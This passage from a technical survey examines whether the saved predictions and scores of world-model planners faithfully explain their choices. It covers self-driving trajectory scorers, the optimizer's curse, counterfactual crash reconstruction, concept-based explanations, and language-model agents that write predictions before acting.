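A model learns most about actions that appear often in its training data. Ordinary drivers rarely swerve across two lanes or stop suddenly on a clear road, so a model trained on their driving has few examples to draw on when a planner simulates these actions. *Back on Track* (2026) adds recordings of a robot trying varied movements, so that its world model learns about more than the robot's usual behaviour.

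Errors also grow along a rollout. Suppose a model overestimates another vehicle's speed, and the error grows by 0.1 metres per second at every half-second step. The vehicle's predicted position is wrong by half a metre after two seconds and by almost four metres after six. *Back on Track* trains its model on gradually longer rollouts, up to 16 steps, so that it learns to handle its own errors.

Shortening the horizon can lower a planner's success rate. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that saw only the first image and then relied on its own predictions for up to 100 steps. The planner succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and in 36 per cent when it looked 30 steps ahead. Letting the five-step planner see the real outcome after every step raised its success rate only to 30 per cent. It then planned from the correct starting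 point, but five steps were too few to show which actions led towards a distant goal.

More data won't correct a model that leaves out how people react. PDM-Closed, for example, forecasts traffic without accounting for the ego vehicle. When it simulates moving into a gap, the driver behind keeps the same speed and may hit the car, though a real driver would probably brake. "The car didn't merge because it predicted a collision" would be a faithful explanation, but the prediction assumes that the driver behind won't react, and the passenger would probably reject that assumption.

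### What the planner predicted, and what would have happened

After an accident, an investigator may want to know what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why even a good world model can give the wrong answer when its inputs are the video from before the accident and the action of braking.

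Suppose a car approaches a junction, and a second later a red car pulls out of a side street. If the first car had accelerated, the red car would still have pulled out. But the earlier video doesn't show the red car, so a model that sees only this video and the new action may produce a realistic future without it. In symbols, the model estimates the first of these probabilities, but the investigator's question is about the second:

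$$p(Y \mid H, a') \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^{+})$$

*Y* is the video that follows, *H* is the earlier video, *a′* is the alternative action and *F*⁺ is the recording of what happened next. To answer the question, a system must first use that recording to work out what the world was like, including the hidden red car. It then changes the action and predicts the result.

No real recording shows what would have happened after a different action, so the researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same scene again. They made 186 test cases in which a vehicle pulled out of a side street, cut in or braked ahead. They recorded three runs of each case. The first showed what happened, the second had the ego vehicle accelerate, slow or stop instead, and the third repeated the second without the event.

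They tested two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld. Each received 1.5 seconds of video and predicted the next second. A score of 1 means the prediction matched the true alternative, 0 means it matched the version without the event, and 0.5 means it resembled both equally.

| Information used | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier video and alternative action | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus the recording of what happened next | 0.70 | 0.67 |

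With only the earlier video, both models' predictions were closer to a world in which the event never happened. To use the later recording, the researchers' program estimated how far away everything in it was and redrew the scene from where the camera would have been. The world model then filled in the parts the recording didn't show. Almost all the improvement came from the redrawn recording, which scored 0.68 and 0.67 before the world model filled in anything.

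Neither model had been trained on CARLA's computer-generated images, which may have lowered their scores. But better images would not solve the main problem, because a model can't predict a particular red car when nothing in its input reveals it.

Zhang and colleagues also scripted the other vehicles to never react. This is reasonable over one second, but less so over longer periods. A pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed down would keep walking in the reconstructed video. The researchers warn that their method would need to handle such reactions before anyone used it to decide liability for an accident.

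An investigator needs both kinds of simulation but has to keep them separate. If the planner had given the red car a 20 per cent chance of appearing, that may have been a good prediction at the time, and the saved rollouts would show how it affected the choice. The reconstruction uses evidence that didn't exist until afterwards, so it can show that braking would have been better, but not that the planner should have predicted this from the evidence available then.

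### Why the winning candidate looks better than it is

Even if a model's errors are random, with no overall bias, the errors in the predictions for the chosen action tend to be in its favour. Suppose every candidate is really worth 10 points, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 2 points. The planner picks the candidate with the highest predicted score, which will be one that the model overrates:

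| Number of candidates | Average predicted score of the winner | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 10 |

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It grows with the number of candidates, so a more thorough search can make it worse. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists it as a weakness of planners that sample many actions. A planner can exploit the errors of a learned scorer in the same way.

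Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, prove a limit on the damage. If the errors have a typical size σ and the planner compares *N* candidates, the chosen one falls short of the best by no more than this on average:

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

If σ is small compared with the differences between candidates, the planner will choose well. The proof assumes that the errors average zero, that they don't depend on a candidate's true quality, and that the candidates are fixed in advance. The cross-entropy method violates the last assumption because it keeps generating new candidates near those that scored best.

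Some planners score each candidate action by the distance between its predicted outcome and a goal image. In one test of these planners, a robot arm had to open a door. The model predicted that the chosen movement would open it, and the decoded picture showed the door open. When the robot made the movement, the door stopped halfway.

To find out why such planners fail, Jia and colleagues took a solution that they knew would work and had the planner score it. If the planner rated it above everything it had tried, the search had missed a good action that the planner would have chosen. Otherwise, the planner had overrated a bad one. These are the results for one world model, DINO-WM, on PushT and on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks:

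| | PushT | Metaworld |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in which the planner preferred the known solution | 29 of 34 | 0 of 67 |
| Successes with the normal search | 62 of 96 | 45 of 112 |
| Successes with a search four times larger | 70 of 96 | 43 of 112 |

In PushT, the usual explanation for a failure is that the planner never tried a good action. A larger search helped there. In Metaworld, the larger search found actions with a better predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but the robot succeeded no more often. With a second world model, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

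The goal measure worked well on real outcomes in Metaworld, rating a random success above a random failure 94 per cent of the time. On predicted outcomes, this fell to 54 per cent, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Part of the trouble was that success required both the object and the robot's hand to end up in the right place, and in 35 of the 67 failures, only the hand was in the wrong place.

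*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) found similar errors close to familiar actions. The researchers slightly changed an action with a known outcome so that the model's prediction matched that outcome even better. When they carried out the changed action in a simulator, the outcome was different.

Because of the curse, a saved record tends to exaggerate how much better the chosen action was. The planner chose that action partly because errors happened to raise its score, but a passenger doesn't choose which alternative to ask about in that way. A record with scores of 15 for changing lane and 10 for following may faithfully report the planner's choice even if the two actions were equally good. An engineer can check by scoring both actions again with a separately trained model, which is less likely to overrate the same one.

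Planners can reduce the problem by staying close to familiar behaviour. *Back on Track* samples candidates around the action the robot's usual policy would take, which makes errors harder to exploit but doesn't eliminate them. The planner also simulates fewer unusual actions, so when someone asks why the robot didn't do something quite different, there may be no saved prediction to show them.

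## What can be explained when the score is learned?

PDM-Closed scores candidates using written rules and a list of the positions of every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. Many newer planners work directly from camera images, without such a list. They rank hundreds or thousands of candidates with a learned scorer, a neural network trained to predict how well each candidate would do. An engineer can still save every score, and the scores still determine which candidate the planner chooses. How much they explain depends on what the network predicts and whether it predicts a separate future for each candidate.

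### Predicting a score instead of calculating it

Researchers train a scorer on recorded drives, because the recordings show what happened next. A simulator such as NAVSIM's moves the car along a candidate trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and then calculates the score. The network learns to predict that score from only the candidate and what the car's sensors recorded before the trajectory starts. The simulation runs only in training, because it depends on the other road users' future movements, which are unknown on the road.

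The scorer also learns the simulator's assumptions, so when it predicts a collision, it predicts what would happen if other drivers didn't react.

Some scorers predict NAVSIM's components separately, and the planner combines them with the benchmark's own formula. These are invented predictions for the lane change behind a slowing vehicle:

| Candidate | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Score |
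|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane | 0.98 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Follow | 0.99 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.85 |

An explanation system can compare these numbers as it would compare calculated ones. For example, an explanation might be that the planner changed lane because it predicted more progress, which outweighed a slightly higher predicted risk. This explanation is faithful because the predictions produced the choice, but predictions are harder to put into words than calculated scores. A prediction of 0.5 for the first component could mean that the car is almost certain to hit a traffic cone, which only halves the score, or that it has a 50% chance of hitting a cyclist.

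Predicted components may also exist for only a few candidates. The planner in *SparseDriveV2* combines 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 candidates. It filters the paths and speed profiles separately, in two stages, until 20 of each remain, and predicts NAVSIM's components only for the resulting 400 combinations. *SparseDriveV2* trains the filter only to prefer paths and speed profiles close to those of a human driver.

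More than 99.8 per cent of the candidates therefore never receive a prediction about collisions or comfort. If a passenger asks why the car didn't use the verge to go around an obstacle, the only faithful answer may be that human drivers rarely take such a path. An answer that the path would have been unsafe would be made up. Because the filter doesn't take speed into account, it can also discard an unusual path that would have been good if driven slowly.

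Other scorers produce a single number. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental planner from the company Motional that rates each of 146 candidates by how closely it resembles human driving. The planner learned to do this from 80 hours of expert driving. A passenger could learn from its record that it rated changing lane as more human-like than following, but not what the manoeuvre was for, and the score has no components to compare. An engineer could still look for causes by changing the scene and rerunning the planner, since that requires only seeing what it chooses.

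### Scores without a future for each candidate

The planner WoTE predicts step by step how the scene will develop for each candidate, then scores the result. Wang and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because a planner can compare candidates without building a complete future for each. Their planner, RFWorld, scores 1,024 candidates without simulating any of them.

RFWorld turns the camera and laser-scanner data into a memory, a grid of numbers that describes the surroundings as seen from above, and uses this same memory for all 1,024 candidates. Each candidate trajectory is a series of points on the grid. For each point, the network reads the memory at a few nearby places, which it has learned to select. It combines what it reads along the whole trajectory to predict the five NAVSIM components and a reward for resembling human driving.

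The memory does seem to hold information about the future. An extra branch of the network, used only in training, draws maps of the road and the vehicles on it at eight future moments. RFWorld scored 90.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM when trained with this branch and 88.4 when trained without it.

Giving up the simulations did not reduce driving quality in the researchers' comparison. With 1,024 candidates, WoTE scored 88.7 and took 49 milliseconds per decision, while RFWorld took 37.5 milliseconds. Engineers who care mainly about speed and benchmark scores have little reason to simulate a future for every candidate.

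The component scores are available for every candidate, including the one the passenger asks about, but the predicted future is not. If the passenger asks what the planner predicted would happen if the car had followed, RFWorld's record might contain a time-to-collision score of 0.95, but no predicted movement of the vehicle ahead. An engineer could switch the map branch back on, but it would produce the same future for every candidate, so it could never show another driver making room in response to a particular one. The scorer doesn't use the maps either. The engineer could also log which places each candidate read from, which would show where the network got its information but not what that information was.

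The planner in *PlanWAM* scores 64 candidates against a single predicted future, which consists of 256 lists of numbers, and has no map to switch on. The researchers trained these numbers to help with planning and deliberately did not require them to contain enough information to redraw the scene.

Researchers can still explain some of this planner's failures in broad terms. On recorded scenes, they can calculate every candidate's true score afterwards and check whether the planner passed over a good candidate or had none to choose. PlanWAM scored 0 on 237 scenes, compared with 314 for a version without the predicted future and the other additions. It made 87 fewer selection errors, so it must have had 10 more failures of other kinds.

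The scorer's input can be as hard to interpret as its predictions. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that compress each camera image into a small set of "scene tokens", typically 16 lists of numbers, without producing a list of detected objects. If such a planner predicts a collision, nothing in its record identifies the vehicle it would hit. Li and colleagues found that the tokens were often nearly identical. Their training method made the tokens more varied, which improved the driving, but the tokens are still not labelled with what they represent.

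### When the score depends on the list

Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *DriveTTO* that a learned score for one candidate can depend on which other candidates the network scores with it. They scored the same pairs of trajectories alongside two different sets of other candidates. The preferred trajectory changed in about 5 per cent of comparisons with one scorer and in 7 to 9 per cent with another.

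This complicates "why not" questions about an action that the planner never considered. Scoring the foil by adding it to the list may change the other scores, perhaps even the winner. To get a fair comparison, Rao and colleagues put both trajectories into the same list, always in the same positions, and use only the difference between their scores. To explain a decision, an engineer would also need the complete original list, since the scores of the top two candidates might not be reproducible without it.

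A longer list can also lead to a worse choice. Rao and colleagues added 960 variations to each list of 64 candidates from six planners. On a scale from 0 to 100, the true score of the best available candidate rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the planner, but the true score of the candidate that the scorer selected fell by between 1.5 and 1.9 points. More candidates give the scorer more chances to overrate one, as with errors in a forward model.

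Longer lists helped in other studies. RFWorld's score rose from 89.6 to 90.5 as its list grew from 256 to 1,024 candidates, and *SparseDriveV2* reports that an older planner kept improving up to 16,384. Longer lists probably helped in these cases because the scorers had trained on the candidates they ranked, whereas most of the variations in Rao and colleagues' test were new to the scorer. Telling someone that the car compared a thousand options therefore doesn't assure them that it chose well.

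The true score is also very sensitive to small changes in a path's endpoint. In 16 recorded scenes, Rao and colleagues generated and scored paths to many slightly different endpoints, more than 20,000 in some scenes. In one scene, the car was coming to a stop, and moving the requested endpoint 5 centimetres sideways lowered the score from 100 to 0 because the simulator registered a collision. The strip of high-scoring endpoints was only 30 centimetres wide. In another scene, a 5-centimetre shift took the car outside the drivable area, and the score again fell from 100 to 0. During a turn, the same shift lowered the score from 96 to 38 because the scores for time to collision and comfort both fell from 1 to 0.

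The score jumps because many of NAVSIM's conditions are all-or-nothing. To predict these jumps correctly from camera images, a scorer would need to be accurate to a few centimetres. A verbal explanation is much coarser. "The car stopped beside the parked van" would describe the path that scored 100 and the path that scored 0 equally well.

### Searching for a higher score

A planner can also use the scorer to look for new candidates. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) treats the learned score as a reward function and searches for the trajectory that maximises it. Its method, TOAD, applies the cross-entropy method to a series of accelerations and turning rates. It starts from the planner's own choice and typically runs five rounds of 64 samples.

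The search can over-optimise by finding trajectories that the scorer overrates, so the learned score rises while the driving gets worse. Xu and colleagues tested this by using three scorers to improve the choices of a planner called DrivoR, which scored 54.6 on a set of difficult scenes before any changes.

| Scorer | Ranking DrivoR's own candidates | Searching for new ones | Searching with extra safeguards |
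|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-A | 38.2 | 24.7 | 54.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 54.8 |
| DrivoR | 54.6 | 56.3 | not reported |

The scorers of GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2 were trained on fixed lists of trajectories. Much of the decline in results came before any search, when these scorers ranked DrivoR's unfamiliar candidates. Searching then made the results far worse with GTRS-A's scorer, but not with SparseDriveV2's. DrivoR's scorer was trained on freshly generated trajectories, which Xu and colleagues suspect is why searching with it helped.

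When GTRS-A's scorer ranked candidates from Hydra-MDP, another planner that uses the same fixed list, the result was 40.3, close to Hydra-MDP's own 40.9. An engineer who tested the scorer only on familiar candidates would have seen no sign of a problem.

TOAD limits over-optimisation partly by changing what it maximises:

$$\text{objective}(u) = S(u) - 0.5\,\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2 - 0.05\,C(u)$$

Here *u* is the series of accelerations and turning rates, and *S* is the learned score of the trajectory it produces. The second term penalises departures from *u*₀, the planner's original choice, because the scorer is more reliable near familiar trajectories. *C* measures how far the trajectory exceeds fixed comfort limits. The program calculates it directly from *u*, so it contains no learned error for the search to exploit. The first samples also stay fairly close to *u*₀, with half the spread of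 the planner's own candidates.

Removing one of these guards, the penalty for departing from the original choice, lowered performance by more than four points for each of the two planners tested. Keeping the number of rounds small also helped, since one planner did best after five rounds and got worse with further searching.

Finally, TOAD compares its result with the planner's original choice and keeps the one with the higher learned score after the comfort penalty. This doesn't guarantee better driving. Average scores rose for all six planners tested on the difficult scenes, but for the three planners examined in detail, TOAD did worse than the original choice in 21 to 35 per cent of scenes, mostly by small margins.

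An explanation also has to include the guards. Suppose a passenger asks why the car didn't move to the far lane. The search may have tried a trajectory in that direction with a higher learned score, then dropped it because it was too far from the original plan. In that case, the reason is the scorer's limits rather than the traffic, and comparing only the learned scores would make the choice look like a mistake.

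Under the extra, stricter safeguards in the table, the search stops early if the scorer's confidence in the best samples falls below 80 per cent of its initial level, and the planner accepts the result only if its own scorer also prefers it. These rules kept DrivoR about as good as before even with the two unsuitable scorers, but brought little improvement.

### Requiring two scorers to agree

Rao and colleagues' method, DriveTTO, refines one planner's choice using scorers from two different planners. It first looks for better endpoints nearby. It then adjusts the path by moving it towards other candidates and by slightly changing the acceleration and steering, and tries blends of the results. In these later steps, the two scorers compare each proposed change with the current plan. DriveTTO accepts a change only if both predict an improvement, and it ranks the acceptable changes by the smaller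 predicted gain. A change with gains of 0.02 and 0.03 would therefore rank above one with gains of 0.10 and 0.01, and a change with gains of 0.10 and −0.01 would be rejected.

On the lists with 960 added candidates, selecting with two scorers gave true scores 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than selecting with one. This roughly cancelled the harm from the longer lists. The two scorers may still share some mistakes, since both had trained on NAVSIM data.

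The researchers tested the complete method on 12,146 scenes. The original planner scored 0 in 198 of them. The table gives averages over three runs, except for large losses, which are scenes whose average score fell by more than 20 points.

| | Zero scores repaired | New zero scores | Large losses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | – | – | – | 94.88 |
| DriveTTO | 102 | 41 | 118 | 95.51 |
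| With an extra check after the early steps | 52 | 16 | 52 | 95.39 |
| With a check of the final plan only | 11 | 3 | 21 | 95.06 |

DriveTTO repaired about half of the zero scores and lowered the overall rate of zeros from 1.63 to 1.13 per cent. But in the 118 scenes with large losses, it lowered the average score from 92 to 41. Some early steps rely on a single scorer, and once DriveTTO accepts a bad change, it compares later changes with the bad plan. Adding a check by both scorers after those steps removed more than half of the large losses, but also half of the repairs.

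The bottom row of the table shows a test in which the researchers kept DriveTTO's final plan only if both scorers preferred it to the original plan. This rule eliminated nearly nine in ten of the repairs, so in most of the scenes that DriveTTO repaired, at least one scorer did not rate the successful plan above the failed one. In those scenes, the explanation "The car changed its plan because both scorers rated the new one higher" would be true of individual steps but false of the overall change. A faithful explanation has to go through the steps, including which plan each change replaced and which scorers took part.

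The gains also need confirmation on new data, because the researchers used some of the test scenes to choose DriveTTO's settings. The method took a median of 1.31 seconds per decision, and they have not tested it in traffic that keeps moving during that time.

### Routing the decision through named concepts

A second scorer may improve the choice, but it doesn't make either score easier to understand. In 2024 Kenny and colleagues tried to clarify the scores in Motional's planner, which had scored each candidate only by its resemblance to human driving. Their method, CW-Net, uses two small networks in place of the original network's last layer, which had turned an internal description of each candidate into a score.

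The first network estimates concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second network calculates the score using only these estimates. The researchers left the rest of the planner unchanged. They trained the first network on labelled driving scenes and the second to make the same choices as the original planner. Its choices matched the original's in 94 to 95 per cent of cases, and the two versions drove almost identically in simulation.

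Kenny and colleagues then put CW-Net in a real car on a closed course. At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The screen showed a high probability for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place and the probability rose by a similar amount. The explanation was useful because it exposed a false input to the planner's decision, which the driver could not have guessed from the road.

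In another test the car stopped reliably for a cyclist while the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver became more careful, which proved justified when the team later found that the planner had no proper input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car each time, so CW-Net's explanation of the planner's choice did not explain the stops.

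### Do the concepts determine the score?

The strongest claim for CW-Net is that its concepts are part of the decision, because the second network would calculate different scores if it received different concept values. Kenny and colleagues also built a simpler version in which the original network drives the car and the concept network runs beside it, using the same internal description. There, an engineer could change every concept value without affecting the scores or the driving, though the concepts might still reflect what the planner was responding to.

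The two versions would look the same to a driver. One of the road tests used a variant of this kind. The car got stuck near parked vehicles, and the driver blamed a pick-up area until the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". After the driver moved the car further from the parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off. This is good evidence that the parked vehicles were holding it up, because the car's behaviour changed when the driver changed the situation, but it doesn't show that the concept value had any effect.

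Even when the concept values determine the score, their names may not describe what they contain. On labelled data, CW-Net's concepts had an average precision of 23 per cent, so the concepts it reported were usually absent. The precision was 2 per cent for "following another vehicle" and zero for "close to cyclist". Yet the second network reproduced about 19 in 20 of the original planner's choices from these values.

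Such poor estimates seem unlikely to support such accurate choices if they carry only the information their names suggest. For instance, a nearby stop sign is present for all 146 candidates or for none, so even a perfect stop-sign detector could not help rank them. But CW-Net calculates its concepts separately for each candidate, and small differences between the values could carry other information about the trajectories. The score would then depend on the "stop sign" value for reasons that have little to do with stop signs. Kenny and colleagues expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more cleanly, and point out that a badly recognised concept can itself reveal a weakness.

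Checking this takes two kinds of experiment. To test whether a concept value matters, an engineer can overwrite it and see whether the ranking changes. The engineer can then test whether its name is accurate by putting a real stopped vehicle in front of the car, or removing one, and seeing whether the value changes accordingly. Removing the cone ruled out the driver's theory but didn't answer either question.

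The cause may also lie outside the scorer. Kenny and colleagues recorded another case of unexplained braking in which the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" was active. They left it out of their main results after discovering that the planner's candidate generator had failed. The concept appeared on the screen at the right moment and would have made a convincing explanation. In an online study, it changed people's minds about why the car had braked, as the other explanations did.

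CW-Net's screen showed concepts only for the chosen trajectory, so it could not directly explain why the planner rejected the others. A high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" doesn't show why the chosen trajectory beat the runner-up, which may have had the same value. An engineer could compare the two sets of concepts, but would still have to work out how the second network weighed them. This comparison is easier with planners that predict NAVSIM's components, at least for the candidates that reach the final round, because their predictions are also named values and anyone can read the formula that combines them into the score.

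## Do language-model agents' written predictions explain their choices?

In some planners, a single language model both predicts outcomes and scores them, tasks that the earlier systems split between a forward model and a scorer. It writes its predictions in ordinary sentences. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced WebDreamer, an agent that carries out tasks on websites. On a shopping site, for example, the model proposed clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. It described what each action would lead to, then rated each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). Ordinary code averaged several ratings for each action and carried out the action with the highest average, clicking "Electronics" (0.8). On 100 tasks on real websites, WebDreamer succeeded 37 per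 cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for an agent that acted without simulating.

An agent's written predictions explain its choice only if the choice depended on them. If a user asks why the agent didn't click "Office Products", an engineer can look up a sentence about what would have happened. The engineer doesn't have to decode a list of numbers, and the alternatives are ones that a person would recognise. But the model might already have favoured "Electronics" and written its predictions to match.

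### Planning what to say

*SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans its side of a conversation. In the paper's example, Alice asks Bob to extend a deadline. The numbers below are invented.

A component called the Representor reads the conversation so far and writes several hypotheses about the situation, including what each person knows, believes and wants. Each hypothesis has a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance that Bob is flexible and a 40 per cent chance that he is strict.

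The Planner then proposes things Alice could say. For each proposal and hypothesis, the Predictor writes out how Bob would understand her words, how he might reply, and what situation each reply would lead to. It has to predict Bob's reply using only information that Bob has. The Planner rates how much each of these branches would help Alice reach her goal, and a proposal's value is the average rating:

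$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s) \sum_{b} P(b \mid s, a)\, v(s,b)$$

Here *a* is the proposal, *s* is a hypothesis, *b* is a branch and *v* is the branch's rating. Suppose asking outright is rated 8 if Bob is flexible and 1 if he is strict, which gives it a value of 5.2. If offering a partial draft first is rated 6 and 5, its value is 5.6. The partial draft looks better because it works fairly well either way.

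Once Bob replies, the Representor updates its hypotheses by Bayes' rule. If a flexible Bob would give a friendly reply 80 per cent of the time and a strict Bob 20 per cent, a friendly reply raises the probability that he is flexible from 60 to 86 per cent.

In SocialDreamer, a language model now reads the proposals, branches and values and writes what Alice will say, although a simple program could pick the proposal worth 5.6. The model may revise a proposal, in which case the Predictor runs again on the new wording, but only to provide predictions for the next update. The log then contains a detailed forecast for the exact sentence Alice said. The model wrote this forecast after choosing the sentence, so an engineer might mistakenly quote it as her reason.

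The researchers tested SocialDreamer on 90 role-played conversations, with another language model as judge. SocialDreamer scored 4.49 out of 10 for achieving its goals, compared with 3.44 for the same model without planning and 3.58 for an earlier method that predicts a single future. The score fell to 4.21 without the Bayesian update, and to 3.93 when the agent also skipped predicting the replies before predicting the resulting situations.

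SocialDreamer made concessions more readily. It reached a deal in 35 of 45 bargaining tasks, compared with 17 for the earlier method, but scored lower than both alternatives on financial benefit. The ratings measure only progress towards the goal, so an explanation based on them might not show what the agent gave up.

These averages show that the extra steps help, but they don't show that a particular forecast determined a particular sentence. Removing a step also changes how much text the model reads before it chooses.

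### Plans inside the model's reasoning

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, have a language model write predictions as part of its reasoning before it acts. Their system, SR²AM, answers questions using web searches and computer code. At each turn, a stage called the configurator determines whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act directly. A new plan describes the current situation, a proposed action, the situation that should follow, and so on. The larger version, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 71.3 per cent on 11 benchmarks, close to the 73.2 per cent of a model more than 20 times its size.

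SR²AM's plans are less useful for explanation than SocialDreamer's record. Each plan contains only one course of action, so there is no scored alternative to help answer a "why not" question. The larger version also learned from plans written partly in hindsight. Another language model read complete records of a third model's work, including the later steps, and inferred what the plan might have been at each point.

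Replacing the sequence of situations and actions in the training examples with unstructured text lowered accuracy only from 66.6 to 65.2 per cent, while removing the free-form reasoning lowered it to 46.8 per cent. Unstructured text can still contain predictions, so the small drop doesn't show that predictions are useless. But an explanation taken only from the plan would leave out the free-form reasoning, on which accuracy depended most.

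### A controlled test in household tasks

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent's own predictions improve its choices in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine.

The researchers collected decisions by having a classical planner play the game. This program has the exact rules and the location of every object, and it searches for the shortest solution. They replaced about a quarter of its actions with random ones so that the situations would include mistakes, then sampled 1,590 decision points. Each had four options: the classical planner's action, two other possible actions, and one that would fail, such as taking an object from a cupboard the agent had left.

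The classical planner then calculated the minimum number of steps to the goal through each option, which is one step plus the length of the shortest solution from the resulting state. A choice was correct if no other option needed fewer steps. Random guessing would be right about 26 per cent of the time.

A language model rated each option from 1 to 9, and code chose the option with the highest rating. Only a short note accompanying each option differed between conditions. The note was the model's own prediction of what would happen in one condition, and in another it was a neutral sentence cut to the same length, to control for the effect of the added text. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

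| Note | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral text of equal length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The purpose of the action | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Predictions swapped between options | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| True result with success and failure reversed | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |

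The models' own predictions helped the scorers no more than the neutral text did. True results helped a lot, so the scorers were able to use good predictions.

The predictions helped so little mainly because of how the models handled impossible actions. Llama predicted that 86 per cent of these would succeed. The two larger models made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but they were most likely to predict a failure when their scorers already ranked the impossible action last. Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it received predictions from Qwen, a better-informed model, instead of its own.

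The results were different over whole games, where the agent had to propose its own actions and keep track of a growing history. Qwen completed 81.3 per cent of 134 games without notes and 90.3 per cent with its own predictions, about as many as with true results (88.8 per cent). Yet most of its predictions were wrong. When it went somewhere new because it had predicted the target object would be there, it found the object only 32 per cent of the time, though this was twice the usual rate for a first visit.

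Notes that contained no predictions, only what the agent had last seen at each destination, raised Qwen's success rate to 87.3 per cent. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions work largely as reminders, putting relevant memories and guesses next to each option. The evidence is weaker for Gemma, whose success rate rose by 6 points with predictions but only 1.5 with reminders alone.

### What follows for faithfulness

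The scorer did worse when its notes were swapped or reversed, so it was using the predictions in them. Accuracy was unchanged in the first experiment, but accuracy is an average, so the predictions may have improved some choices and worsened others.

One of Llama's decisions shows such a change. The agent was at a rubbish bin and had to pick up a CD it had just seen there. Without notes, taking the CD had the highest rating, 7.34, and going to the bin, where the agent already was, had 6.82. Llama then predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD. This raised the rating of the useless move to 7.47, and the agent chose it. The explanation "the agent went to the bin because it predicted finding the CD there" is therefore faithful, even though the choice was bad.

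A written prediction can match the real reason for a choice without affecting that choice. Suppose the scorer gives "open the drawer" a low rating because the agent is across the room, and the note also predicts that nothing will happen. Deleting the note might not change the choice, since the scorer can infer the same thing from the history. Either the history or the note is enough, as with the car facing both a pedestrian and a red light. A user who reads the note learns correctly that trying to open the drawer would do nothing, but would be wrong to infer that the agent rejected the action because it had simulated it.

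Chen and Chen studied fairly small models that looked one step ahead, and training may give predictions a larger role. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that a model trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time when it wrote both a plan and a prediction, compared with 25.6 per cent for a version that wrote only a plan. Some of the difference may come from what the two versions learned in training rather than from the predictions written before each move.

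Predictions that do determine a choice can still be too optimistic. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), an agent used a language model to predict the results of candidate moves in a multiplayer game. When the model had no access to the other players' moves, comparing more candidates raised the predicted gain from the chosen move but not the actual gain. This is the optimizer's curse again, and well-written predictions may make it harder to notice.

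### Which steps does code carry out?

In PDM-Closed, code does both the scoring and the selection, so anyone with the program and its record can confirm that the predictions produced the choice. A language model can instead do the scoring, the final selection or both.

SimAct, a planning tool in *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), changes only how the agent selects a plan. The agent proposes up to four plans for the day, and the environment simulates each one using a forecast built from information the agent could know. Code then recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day's tasks, but the agent may override the recommendation.

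| Planner | From prediction to score | From score to action |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Formula | Code takes the highest, apart from emergency stops |
| WebDreamer | Language model | Code takes the highest |
| SimAct | Formula | Code recommends, language model chooses |
| SocialDreamer | Language model | Language model |

For each language model in the table, the record shows what the model received and what it produced, but not that the first determined the second. Even accurate simulations may have little influence on a model's choices. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment to try actions in. Average success fell for six of them. GPT-5 used the copy in only about a fifth of tasks, and models that did use it often misread the results or kept replanning without progress.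 All nine models are now old, and newer ones may use simulations better.

### Changing the text to see whether the choice changes

The clearest test of these links is to alter the written step and see whether the result changes accordingly. Chen and Chen did this by reversing the notes, so that they described possible actions as failing and impossible ones as succeeding. With these notes, Qwen chose an impossible action in 12.4 per cent of decisions, up from 3.7 per cent without notes.

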